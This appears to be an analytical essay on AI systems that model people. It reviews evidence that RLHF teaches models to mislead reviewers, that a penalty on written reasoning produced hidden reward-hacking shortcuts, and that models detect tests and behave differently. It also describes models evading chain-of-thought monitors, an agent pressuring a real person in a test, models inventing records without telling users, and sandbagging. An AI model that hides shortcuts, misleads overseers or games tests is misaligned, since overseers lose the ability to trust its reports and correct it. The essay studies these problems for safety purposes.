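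Governments have responded mainly with consumer protection law and rules for companion chatbots. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October, accusing it of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states cite sycophancy as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and award penalties and damages (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026). They also call ChatGPT a public nuisance. Public nuisance claims concern harm to a whole community, so they suit a small risk spread over many people. To prove this claim, the states will probably need evidence of what would have happened without ChatGPT, whereas the claim that OpenAI misled the public depends more on what the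 company knew and said. California's companion chatbot law took effect in 2026, and the parents of a 13-year-old have used it to sue Google over conversations with its Gemini chatbot (Common Dreams, *'Should Terrify All of Us'*).

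## Testing systems that can model their testers

Kumar and Garrabrant expected human approval to become weaker evidence of quality once a system had learned what people approve of. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 fits that prediction, but it doesn't show how many more bad answers got past reviewers. To measure that, researchers need tasks with known right answers, so they can count the wrong answers people accept.

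### Reviewers before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models of about 7 billion parameters each. One model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote computer programs. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and could run it on their own tests. Reviewers earned more for correct judgments.

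The researchers trained the first model twice, once with a reward model based on people's ratings of similar answers and once with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to build a reward model for the second task, so they rewarded the model for passing two simple tests per problem. The test results matched the students' judgments almost as well as the students' judgments matched one another.

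| Task and source of reward | Reviewers' error rate before RLHF | After | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely changed. In the first case, the reviewers were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. They used the full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become careless.

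Suppose half of a model's answers are right and reviewers accept 80% of the right ones. At the rates in the first row, an accepted answer would be right 66% of the time before RLHF and 55% afterwards. After RLHF, then, a reviewer's approval would raise the chance that an answer is right only from 50% to 55%. The drop is smaller than in the invented transit example, but the rates behind it come from ordinary training methods and real reviewers.

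When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved, and the models' remaining mistakes fooled people far less often. The problem therefore came from a reward that imitated fallible judgments, and reinforcement learning does not always cause it. The experiment does not show how much the models represented about their reviewers. They may have learned only a style that hurried readers find convincing.

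These models are now very old, but the pattern has reappeared with AI reviewers. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* describes attempts to retrain a model that was underperforming on purpose, with weaker models judging its answers. Reinforcement learning alone mostly raised the reward without raising accuracy, but training the model on example answers before reinforcement learning recovered 88% to 99% of its ability.

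### A penalty on written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and companies monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. The reasoning can reveal a problem that does not show up in the final answer, as long as training does not reward the model for making its reasoning look innocent.

Google accidentally did something close to this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended) also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% during training, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

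The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions. If these features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who judged the run by how often the model discussed shortcuts would have wrongly concluded that the problem had more than halved.

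Suppose a model gains one extra point for taking a shortcut and loses two for discussing it. A model that takes the shortcut and discusses it loses a point, one that does the task properly neither gains nor loses points, and one that takes the shortcut silently gains a point. Raising the penalty to ten points doesn't remove the incentive to take the shortcut silently, because the penalty applies only when the model discusses it.

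This was in-loop optimisation, the kind of pressure that worried Kumar and Garrabrant most. The penalty acted during training, so each adjustment could favour reasoning that avoided it. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about equally often throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop discussing them in the first run.

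The accident also shows that an audit can lose its independence even when the system barely models people. A system that knew nothing about people could still learn to leave out whatever words lowered its score. Kumar and Garrabrant were right about what happens when training optimizes against a check, but keeping a system ignorant of its reviewers would not keep the audit independent if developers trained the system on the reviewers' verdicts.

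For this reason, Google's policy is to avoid training models directly against its monitors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suspects in *Gemini 4 Argon* that less direct pressure may still affect what models write. For instance, rewarding tidy final answers might also make the reasoning tidier.

Written reasoning was an incomplete record even before this accident. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether models that used hints slipped into test questions also mentioned them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). But leaving out a hint isn't always concealment. Exame also describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showing that a hint can influence the written steps without being named. For some models, more than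 half of the supposedly unfaithful explanations were faithful by other measures.

### When a model suspects a test

A reviewer can judge everything in a test correctly and still be misled if the model behaves differently elsewhere. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that, depending on the model, the models mentioned a possible test in their written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use.

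All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, even though one might expect a model that suspects a test to behave better. Their guesses about the test's purpose seem to have affected their behavior. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it mistook the genuine warning for one of those instructions.

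The score therefore depended partly on how well a model inferred what the examiners were testing. Kumar and Garrabrant feared something similar, although here it made the models look worse. The evidence is only a correlation, and some versions of the task may have made both the test's purpose and the right action more obvious. Infobae also notes that the researchers could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

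People usually worry that models will behave better when they think they are being tested. A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, found this effect. Models took more covert actions when researchers removed signs of test awareness from their reasoning, and fewer when researchers added them (The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*). But *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2026 experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic that found the opposite. They trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks with automatic grading. It still refused harmful requests from ordinary users, but would carry some out if it was told that it would be graded and could see a grader.

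A high rate of evaluation awareness makes a test less reliable, but it doesn't show whether the test overstates or understates misbehavior. Suppose a model suspects a test in 80% of test runs and 10% of real cases. If it misbehaves 1% of the time when suspicious and 10% otherwise, the test will show a rate of 2.8% when the real rate is 9.1%. If those two rates are swapped, the test will show 8.2% when the real rate is 1.9%. Testers could look only at runs where the model voices no suspicion, but for the most suspicious of Hsu and Arnesen's models that would leave about one run in six, and the model might still have had suspicions it did not write down.

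Evaluation awareness seems to be growing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of it than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz also found much more of it in Gemini 4 Argon, based on Google's safety report, than in Google's earlier models. In one test, Argon decided against sabotage, reasoning that "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". Because its stated reason was that researchers would write about it, the test gives little assurance about how Argon would act when it doesn't expect a paper.

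Anthropic's 2026 risk report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Companies can make tests more realistic, for example by building them from real conversations, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that an environment that seems real to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next.

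Tests are still useful for comparing models. OpenAI found that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. A company could use such a test to choose between two models, but it would have much less reason to trust the exact failure rate from the test.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 pressured a real person outside the test in pursuit of its task. AISI reported that no real-world harm resulted.

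Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people affected were simulated. It also frequently went ahead even though, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A model that behaves worse when it thinks nobody is real could also do harm outside tests, since Hsu and Arnesen's models suspected a test in up to 23.5% of real cases.

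In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 committed the same misconduct in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. AISI (2026) found that newer Claude models behaved better but also mentioned being tested more often. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from recognizing the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If it comes from recognizing the test, the newer models may be no safer in real use.

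### What inspection can distinguish

If inspectors don't trust a model's behaviour in tests, they could try to examine its internal activity instead. Garrabrant doubted that this would ever distinguish modelling people from manipulating them.

Wen and colleagues used a probe, like those that estimate a user's traits, to look for flawed programs. On a model that researchers have deliberately trained to write flawed code when it sees a certain trigger, the method identifies the flawed program in a pair of one flawed and one sound program 99.3% of the time. On the model that had become misleading through RLHF, it did little better than chance, even after the researchers had tried many variations.

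This may be because the two models represented different things. A model trained to plant faults has to represent when to plant one, but a model that has only learned to write convincing programs may have no internal sign that a particular program is wrong, leaving the probe nothing to detect. If so, inspectors looking for deliberate deception could miss a system that misleads people without aiming to.

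Researchers have since linked some internal patterns to sycophancy. These patterns help reduce it in some models, but they don't yet answer Garrabrant's objection. An assistant that has inferred that a widower is lonely could use this to suggest a local choir, or to persuade him to keep paying for its company. A probe for loneliness would give the same reading in both cases. A probe for sycophancy might catch flattery, but the assistant could persuade him to keep paying without flattering him.

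Inspectors could change the model's estimate of the widower's loneliness and see how its replies change. This would show that the estimate affects the advice, but a helpful assistant should also respond to loneliness. Inspectors would still have to decide whether the replies served the widower's interests. The probes and steering experiments so far don't meet the fairer test, which is to distinguish a helpful model from a manipulative one that has the same information about users. His doubt therefore remains, though the results don't justify his stronger view that the task is hopeless.

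Shah's optimism rested on more than a single probe. In his conversation with Garrabrant, oversight also included searching for situations in which a system fails and checking what it would have done in other circumstances. This broader approach has had successes. Google found the unmentioned shortcuts because it could examine the solutions as well as the reasoning. OpenAI gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour, and they have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. However, such searches don't show how much the auditors missed.

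Early evidence also suggested that models would be poor at disguising their written reasoning. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about what its reasoning should contain only 0.3% of the time, and most other models tested did so less than 10% of the time (The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*). Training on tasks with checkable answers had weakened this control.

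That result looks less reassuring now. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control over its reasoning, which nobody noticed at its release because the test did not exist yet. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitors of its reasoning better than its predecessor did. Gemini 4 Argon can often evade them too, though Mowshowitz notes that doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. Shah has been right so far that overseers can catch a great deal without solving Garrabrant's problem, but some of their best tools are becoming less effective as models improve.

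### Making the check independent

Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to protect the audit by keeping information about the auditors out of the system. Another option is to let the system have any information about people and use a check that this information cannot influence. Machine-checked proofs are the clearest example.

A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. The author's reputation and the elegance of the argument don't affect the result. AI can now use this check on very hard problems. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and Mowshowitz mentions a Lean proof made with Claude.

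In the transit example, 30% of designs were good, 90% of good designs passed review, and the chance that a passed design was good fell from 79% to 33% once the system had learned what reviewers liked. Suppose that 30% of the proofs submitted to a proof checker are valid, and that the checker accepts only one invalid proof in a million. An accepted proof is then valid more than 99.999% of the time, however much the system knows about mathematicians. Developers can even use the checker for in-loop optimisation, training a model against it, because the only reliable way to get more proofs accepted is to write more valid ones.

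People still have to make sure the checker has no serious bugs and the formal statement means what they intended. A mistake in a definition could turn a hard theorem into an easy one with the same name. But reading the statement and its definitions is usually much less work than checking a long proof, and it gives people far fewer chances to be persuaded by an error.

An automatic check can still be a poor one. Wen and colleagues' automatic programming reward used only two simple tests, and a wrong program could pass both. The benchmark they used has an average of 34 tests per problem. Qi and colleagues' version of Claude learned to cheat from badly made tasks that were graded automatically. Checks on most software are more reliable than these but less reliable than a proof, because engineers can test many inputs but rarely write down everything a program should do.

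Advice is much harder to check. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to move her father, who has dementia, into a care home. A program can add up the fees and confirm that the home has a licence, but it cannot work out how much weight she should give to the strain on her marriage or to her promise that he would never have to leave his house. Two years later she may have a firm opinion about the decision, but she will not know how the other choice would have turned out, and the assistant's arguments may have influenced how she judges the result.

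The same is true of policy. For the transit system, software can check that the trains fit the tunnels and that the timetable never puts two trains on one stretch of track, but it can't decide whether lower fares are worth having fewer stations. The city could count passengers, which would be a more independent measure than the planners' approval, but only after it had dug the tunnels. Experiments can help with choices that are easy to reverse, such as fares on a few routes, though somebody still has to decide which results count as success. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this difficulty in *Thoughts on Human Models*, which uses theorem proving as an example of a task that doesn't depend on people, then asks how anyone would use a solution to it to make the future better.

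For questions like these, developers have to rely on human or AI judgment, but they can choose reviewers less likely to share the system's blind spots. In one simulated security test, AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to review records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. According to Exame, the reviewing model missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. The number of records is unknown, and other studies have found that reading the reasoning helps. AISI warned that models from one family may fail in the same places. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, which AISI said made its evaluations less effective.

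OpenAI has also begun to admit outside reviewers. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models (thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. These reviewers have less reason than OpenAI's staff to want a good result, but a model that has learned what people find convincing may be able to convince them too.

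## Whether capable AI can be built without models of people

Reviewers would have less reason to worry that an AI system might talk them into approval if it knew very little about people. Yudkowsky and Hubinger each described how developers might build such a system. Most objections are about whether it is possible and whether anyone would want the result. Some specialised scientific systems now come close to the idea, but general models trained on human writing have produced the broadest results in mathematics.

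### Two kinds of behaviorist genie

Arbital describes two ways to build a behaviorist genie. The first is an AI, possibly one that can rewrite its own code, that detects when a problem is about to require modeling a mind and passes the problem to a small set of approved models. For example, an AI designing a footbridge needs to know how crowds walk, because people tend to fall into step on a swaying bridge. It could use an approved formula for the force and rhythm of footsteps without modeling what anyone on the bridge is thinking.

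This design needs a very reliable detector for models of minds, and predicting even ordinary things can involve such models. The price of steel, for example, depends partly on what buyers think other buyers will do. The design also needs what Arbital calls a nonperson predicate, a test that certifies that a computation is not a person who could suffer. The test would have to cover every hypothesis the AI might consider, have no loopholes, and still approve enough harmless computations for the AI to do its job. A similar test would have to cover every change the AI might make to itself. The ban on modelling minds must also survive those changes, since an AI whose goals concern only footbridges might treat the ban as an obstacle and delete it.

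The second kind of behaviorist genie does not improve itself, and its builders know its algorithms. They choose its abilities one by one and give it little capacity for modelling people. They already know what kinds of model it contains, so they don't have to search its thoughts for human models. But they must still stop it from creating a human model somewhere else, for instance by writing another program that contains one.

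Arbital suggests a possible exception for the programmers. The AI could have a better model of what they intend than of anyone else's mind, as long as the model was not good enough for the AI to manipulate them. An AI that takes orders probably needs something like this, but nobody knows how well it could understand the programmers' intentions before it could also manipulate them.

Yudkowsky later wrote a list of principles for a limited AI as part of a work of fiction, and *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces the list. In it he explains why the AI should also avoid modelling minds that aren't human. An AI that modelled them might start to suspect that hostile aliens had built the box it was running in, and would punish it unless it influenced its operators in some way. Another principle, "domaining", is to keep subjects apart, so that an AI working out how to build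 a molecular machine doesn't use what it knows about its operators. Even in this cautious list, then, Yudkowsky assumes that the AI has some model of its operators, and tries to confine that model.

Neither design is much like a modern neural network. Engineers choose a network's size, data and rewards, but they discover what it has learned only after training, and only in part. They have nothing like the detector that the first design requires, and they don't know the network's algorithms, which the second design requires them to know.

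### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version for machine learning. Developers would train a STEM AI only on technical problems and use tools that examine its internal workings to make sure it wasn't modeling anything else. The restricted data and inspection would serve the same purpose as the known algorithms in Yudkowsky's second design.

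Hubinger asked the same four questions about all 11 proposals. The first, outer alignment, is whether people would like a system that pursued its training objective perfectly. He thought they probably wouldn't in the case of STEM AI, because the best possible problem-solver would have reasons to seek things that help with almost any problem, such as more computers, which could bring it into conflict with people.

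He hoped that the answer to the second question, inner alignment, would prevent this. Inner alignment is whether training produces a system that pursues the intended objective. A STEM AI that never reasoned about anything outside its permitted subjects might never identify people as obstacles. But a model that reasons only about permitted subjects could still create another model that doesn't, so Hubinger wanted a further safeguard. Developers could prevent the model from containing any part that searches for ways to reach a goal, or make sure that the goal of any such part is only to produce the immediate answer. He thought either would be easier without human models, since modelling an agent may make a system more like an agent itself.

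The other two questions are about competition. Training competitiveness is whether a leading team could use the method without losing its lead, and Hubinger thought this depended on how hard scientific problems are for machine learning compared with language. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want from advanced AI. A STEM AI couldn't do most of them, but he noted that curing major illnesses or developing nanotechnology might be worth more than everything else an AI could do.

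Hubinger's most serious reservation was that a STEM AI could not help with alignment, the problem of making AI do what people want. STEM AI was the only one of the 11 proposals with this defect. Its discoveries might make advanced AI easier to build without making it safer. Developers could use it to work on technology that might help indirectly, such as running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, but Hubinger was unsure how well this would work. Garrabrant gave a similar example, which he called silly, in which an AI with no human models helps turn Jupiter into a supercomputer and invent brain scanners, and simulated people then work on the remaining problems. He accepted that this only postponed the question of how to get human values into the future.

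Recent safety work supports Hubinger's reservation. The AI auditors that caught OpenAI's models inventing replacement records had to understand that a user would want to know about the invention. A system with knowledge only of chemistry might detect that two files differed, but not why the difference mattered.

### Telling the system what to do

Kumar and Garrabrant raised several objections to their own proposal. One is that tasks reveal something about the people who set them. A city that wants an AI to design a transit system must tell it how many passengers travel at each hour, which reveals when people work. The city must also specify how wide the doors should be, which reveals roughly how wide people are.

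This leak matters less than it first appears to, because knowing how wide passengers are wouldn't help an AI flatter the planners. It would learn more about how to please them from a file of rejected designs with their comments, which the city could leave out.

A harder problem is specifying the task without having the AI learn what people want. Shah argued that to choose a good plan from an enormous number, an AI needs many bits of information about what people want. Each bit halves the number of possible plans, so ten bits can reduce about a thousand plans to one. In Shah's view, an AI with enough bits to choose well already understands people very well, and one with fewer would be much less useful.

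But the bits don't have to be about psychology. An engineer can specify a battery by its weight, voltage, cost and working temperature. These numbers carry a lot of information about what customers want but almost none about how to deceive them. Shah's argument is much stronger for a task like running a hospital ward, where people would struggle to list everything that matters.

Yudkowsky hoped that a general rule against side effects could replace much of this information. In the comments on Arbital, he gave the example of an AI that makes a burrito. It could avoid affecting things unnecessarily and tell someone about any large effects it expected, without having to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. It would sometimes be too cautious or ask a pointless question, but he thought this was much easier to achieve than reliably predicting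 what people would consider harmful.

Yudkowsky recognised that such a rule is hard to write. In his later list, he warns that an AI told to minimise its impact might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient died anyway, because a survivor would go on affecting the world.

### The pseudo-genie

In the same comments, Christiano argued for letting an AI predict its users. He asked Yudkowsky to imagine a genie that works safely as long as it can consult people. A "pseudo-genie" is the same system, except that it skips most of these consultations and instead predicts the person's answer and acts as if they had given it.

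The advantage is that people would have much less to do. A real genie needs people for every medium- or long-term decision. They may need advice from other AI systems to make those decisions, and those systems need people too. If each decision led to three more, the fifth level down would have 243 decisions. Christiano thought this would quickly make the genie impractical.

He argued that the pseudo-genie could fail catastrophically only if its predictions were wrong or if the original genie would also have failed. He expected most wrong predictions to be harmless, because an AI doesn't need a subtle understanding of human values to predict that Christiano wouldn't give an order that would kill him.

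Yudkowsky largely accepted the argument about the two kinds of failure, but he thought dangerous prediction errors could look reasonable. He imagined ten barrels that a person can see into and an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the person says "red" for each, so the AI predicts "red" for the tenth. The tenth contains white balls, which is obvious to the person, but the AI had no way of knowing.

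Small errors could also add up. Suppose an operator has a 1% chance of raising an important objection in any round of instructions. Over 500 independent rounds, the operator would have a 99.3% chance of raising it at least once. A system that always acted on the operator's most likely response would never act on the objection, although its predictions would be right 99% of the time. Choosing responses at random, in proportion to their probability, would solve this version of the problem. It would not help if the operator would object only after noticing a gradual change, because someone who sees only a few of the rounds may never notice it.

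Modern preference training also replaces most human judgments with a reward model's predictions. So far the results have mostly resembled Christiano's regrettable errors rather than a catastrophe. But he allowed that something might go wrong if an AI optimised its plans to avoid being classified as objectionable, "which seems like it should never ever happen". Preference training does something similar when it adjusts an assistant to score well with a model of human approval. The sycophancy that can result supports Yudkowsky's concern about searching for whatever people will approve, though the harm has been far smaller than he feared.

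### Learning to reason without human examples

Even if people could specify every task, the AI would still have to learn how to do each one. Shah thought an AI could learn general reasoning much more easily from people than through something like evolution. Human writing contains many examples of people breaking problems into parts, trying an approach and correcting their mistakes. A system without these examples would have to find these methods by trial and error. Garrabrant replied that researchers could use general ideas about good decision-making without copying how people decide.

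Shah also thought that a STEM AI would become more dangerous as it became more capable. He mostly accepted that a system somewhat smarter than people would be safe if it knew nothing about them, because it couldn't plan a successful betrayal. But a far more capable system with goals of its own might want more resources and so start studying the outside world, where it would find people and could learn about them very quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such a system forever.

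They also disagreed at first about what would have happened without safety research. Garrabrant thought the field might have stayed closer to just solving problems, because safety researchers had introduced so much analysis of human preferences. Shah replied that developers would have used human feedback anyway, since it is far easier than writing a reward function, and Garrabrant conceded that Shah was probably right. The success of assistants fits Shah's view but can't prove it, because safety researchers, including Christiano, helped develop the method the companies adopted.

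The commercial argument is easier to judge because, as Christiano expected, no leading company has given up its general assistant for a system that can't help with everyday tasks involving people, such as discussing a letter to a landlord. Shah concluded that research on avoiding human models would matter only in unusual circumstances, such as strong international coordination or one group getting far ahead of the rest. Even that group's AI could not predict how society would respond to its actions, so people would have to do most of the planning. Shah guessed that using human feedback was more than a hundred times as likely to work as avoiding human models.

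### Specialised systems and general ones

Some of the best scientific AI has little or no model of people. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, using only the rules. The company's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins by training on their sequences and on structures measured in laboratories. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which *Nature* published in August 2026, learned from weather data. The US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools, according to AFP.

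These systems would be close to zero on Shah's scale of human modelling. They also avoid most of the problem with audits. If the hurricane model forecasts that a storm will reach Tampa on Thursday, meteorologists can check on Friday whether it did, and a persuasive forecast would not change where the storm went.

Each of these fields has something that can replace human judgment in training. The rules of Go determine who has won, and biologists and meteorologists have collected decades of measurements. Few subjects have so good a substitute. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that machine learning most easily automates tasks whose results a computer can verify. For other tasks, developers must either hope that a model's abilities carry over from verifiable ones or have it imitate people.

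General language models now lead in mathematics, even though proof-checking programs should have made it one of the best subjects for a STEM AI.

An experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the model was general-purpose and worked in ordinary language without mathematical software. DeepMind's AlphaProof, by contrast, combined a neural network with formal methods. The reinforcement learning system behind the OpenAI model also helped train ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web.

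The problems soon became much harder. OpenAI used an internal version of Astra, then its next major model, to solve ten open problems. The solutions cost only about $2,000 in computing at the prices of its existing Sol model, according to the announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. One result was that non-sofic groups exist, which means some infinite algebraic structures can't be approximated by finite ones in a particular way. Sol and Anthropic's Fable, both publicly available, then proved the same result in their ordinary chat windows. Assistants that people use for everyday tasks such as email could therefore also settle a central question in group theory.

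OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced in September that an internal system had shown the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented results on 372 problems (the count is from Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented its proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus.

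OpenAI has said little about what it trained the newest models on. It credits the 6 October results to the "internal frontier model" that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and plans to release that model. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* states that training began on 28 August. The first agents started on the problem only a few days later, according to the account that Willison (2026) quotes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. Pretraining a large model normally takes much longer, so OpenAI probably continued training an existing one.

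Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and had put their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions. Willison quotes him as saying he was told that the model did not look up user data, but got no answer about training. So it is unclear how much the model learned from people working on the same subject.

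These results are good evidence for Shah's view that learning from people is the easier route, but weaker evidence that it is the only one. Companies have strong commercial reasons to invest in general models, so a system trained only on mathematics has probably never had comparable money and computing power. The new results could make such a system easier to build, because OpenAI has released formal versions of many of its proofs. Developers could train a STEM AI on a large collection of these with little ordinary prose. It would still learn which questions mathematicians find interesting, but not much about how to persuade them.

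People might find a STEM AI hard to use, because explaining a proof requires some idea of what the reader already knows, and a STEM AI would deliberately lack it. Even OpenAI's model, which presumably learned a great deal from human writing, produced a 166-page proof for the Navier–Stokes problem that mathematicians struggled to learn from. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, as saying that the proof was "not written for humans". For its October release, OpenAI described its manuscripts as raw research data and recruited outside experts to organise efforts to understand them.

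### Removing people from the training data

Developers might instead train a language model on ordinary text with one subject removed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a test of this that filtered material related to biological threats out of the pretraining data. The resulting models were hard to retrain on the missing knowledge, and they did about as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered data. However, they could still use dangerous information included in the prompt.

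This is the closest current practice comes to the first kind of behaviorist genie. The filter screens the training data for a forbidden subject, whereas Yudkowsky's detector would screen the AI's thinking. But people would be harder to filter out than dangerous biology, which is a small subject, because they appear in almost all the data.

If 0.01% of a 10-trillion-token collection concerned biological threats and 80% revealed something about how people think, a filter that caught 99.9% of both would leave a million tokens about biological threats and 8 billion about people, more than anyone could read in a lifetime. It would also remove most of the collection. The remaining fifth might contain many tables and much computer code but few explanations, because a good explanation is written with a reader in mind. Even a physics textbook reveals something about how students think when it warns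 them not to forget the minus sign.

Developers could do better by choosing what data to include than by trying to filter out everything else. Yudkowsky's list also recommends this, calling it "whitelisting". A collection of protein sequences, star positions and formal proofs contains very little psychology to filter out. But training on it would produce a set of specialised systems or a STEM AI, not an assistant that lacks only knowledge of psychology.

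A filtered assistant would also learn about people from its users. If models trained without biology data can use biological information in a prompt, a model trained without psychology data could presumably use what users write about their hopes and fears. It might use this information less skilfully, but developers couldn't withhold it without preventing users from talking to the assistant.

Training on problems with checkable answers takes human raters out of that stage, but it does not avoid human models, because developers normally apply it to a model that has already learned from human text. To avoid them, developers would have to train a system without human data from the start, as they did with AlphaZero. Nobody has shown that this can produce general reasoning outside games and other subjects where results can be scored reliably.

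### Modelling people without trying to please them

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed keeping the human model and removing the reward for approval. His "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions about it, but would have no goals of its own. One part would produce theories that might explain the available data. Another would use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true:

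P(answer | data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory).

The sum covers all the theories under consideration, and a theory counts for more if the data support it. The formula doesn't depend on whether the user likes the answer.

The system would treat what people write as evidence to explain rather than something to imitate. Suppose a woman writes that herbal tea cured her cold. An assistant trained on approval might agree with her. This system would instead compare how likely she was to write that if the tea works and if it doesn't. Say it starts by giving the tea a 5% chance of working. If the tea works, there is a 50% chance that someone like her would write this. If it doesn't, there is still a 40% chance, because most colds go away and people credit whatever they took. Her claim then raises the probability that the tea works to only about 6%.

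The 40% in this calculation is a human model. Without some idea of why people make false claims, the system couldn't learn much from human writing. Bengio's proposal is therefore almost the reverse of Hubinger's. It lets the system learn about people, including how they deceive themselves, but is designed to give it no reason to use this knowledge against them.

That would address the first of the five predictions drawn from the case against human models, because training would no longer reward answers for looking good. The system could also help with safety. Bengio suggests using it to estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and blocking the action if the probability is too high. A STEM AI could not do this for any harm that depended on how people would react.

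But people could still misuse the human model. A salesman could ask the system how likely a widow is to sign a contract after reading each of a hundred messages, then send her the one most likely to get her signature. The system would only answer questions, and the salesman would supply the goal, as with the clinic's reminders.

The system might also have to do some of the searching itself. Hubinger raised this problem for microscope AI, a related proposal in which people study what a predictive model has learned and make the decisions themselves. To answer a question such as "What is the best action for this person to take?", a model probably has to run some kind of search. Developers could block such questions, but they are among the ones people most often bring to an assistant. The woman deciding whether to move her father into a care home wants to know what to do, and a list of probabilities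 might not help her much.
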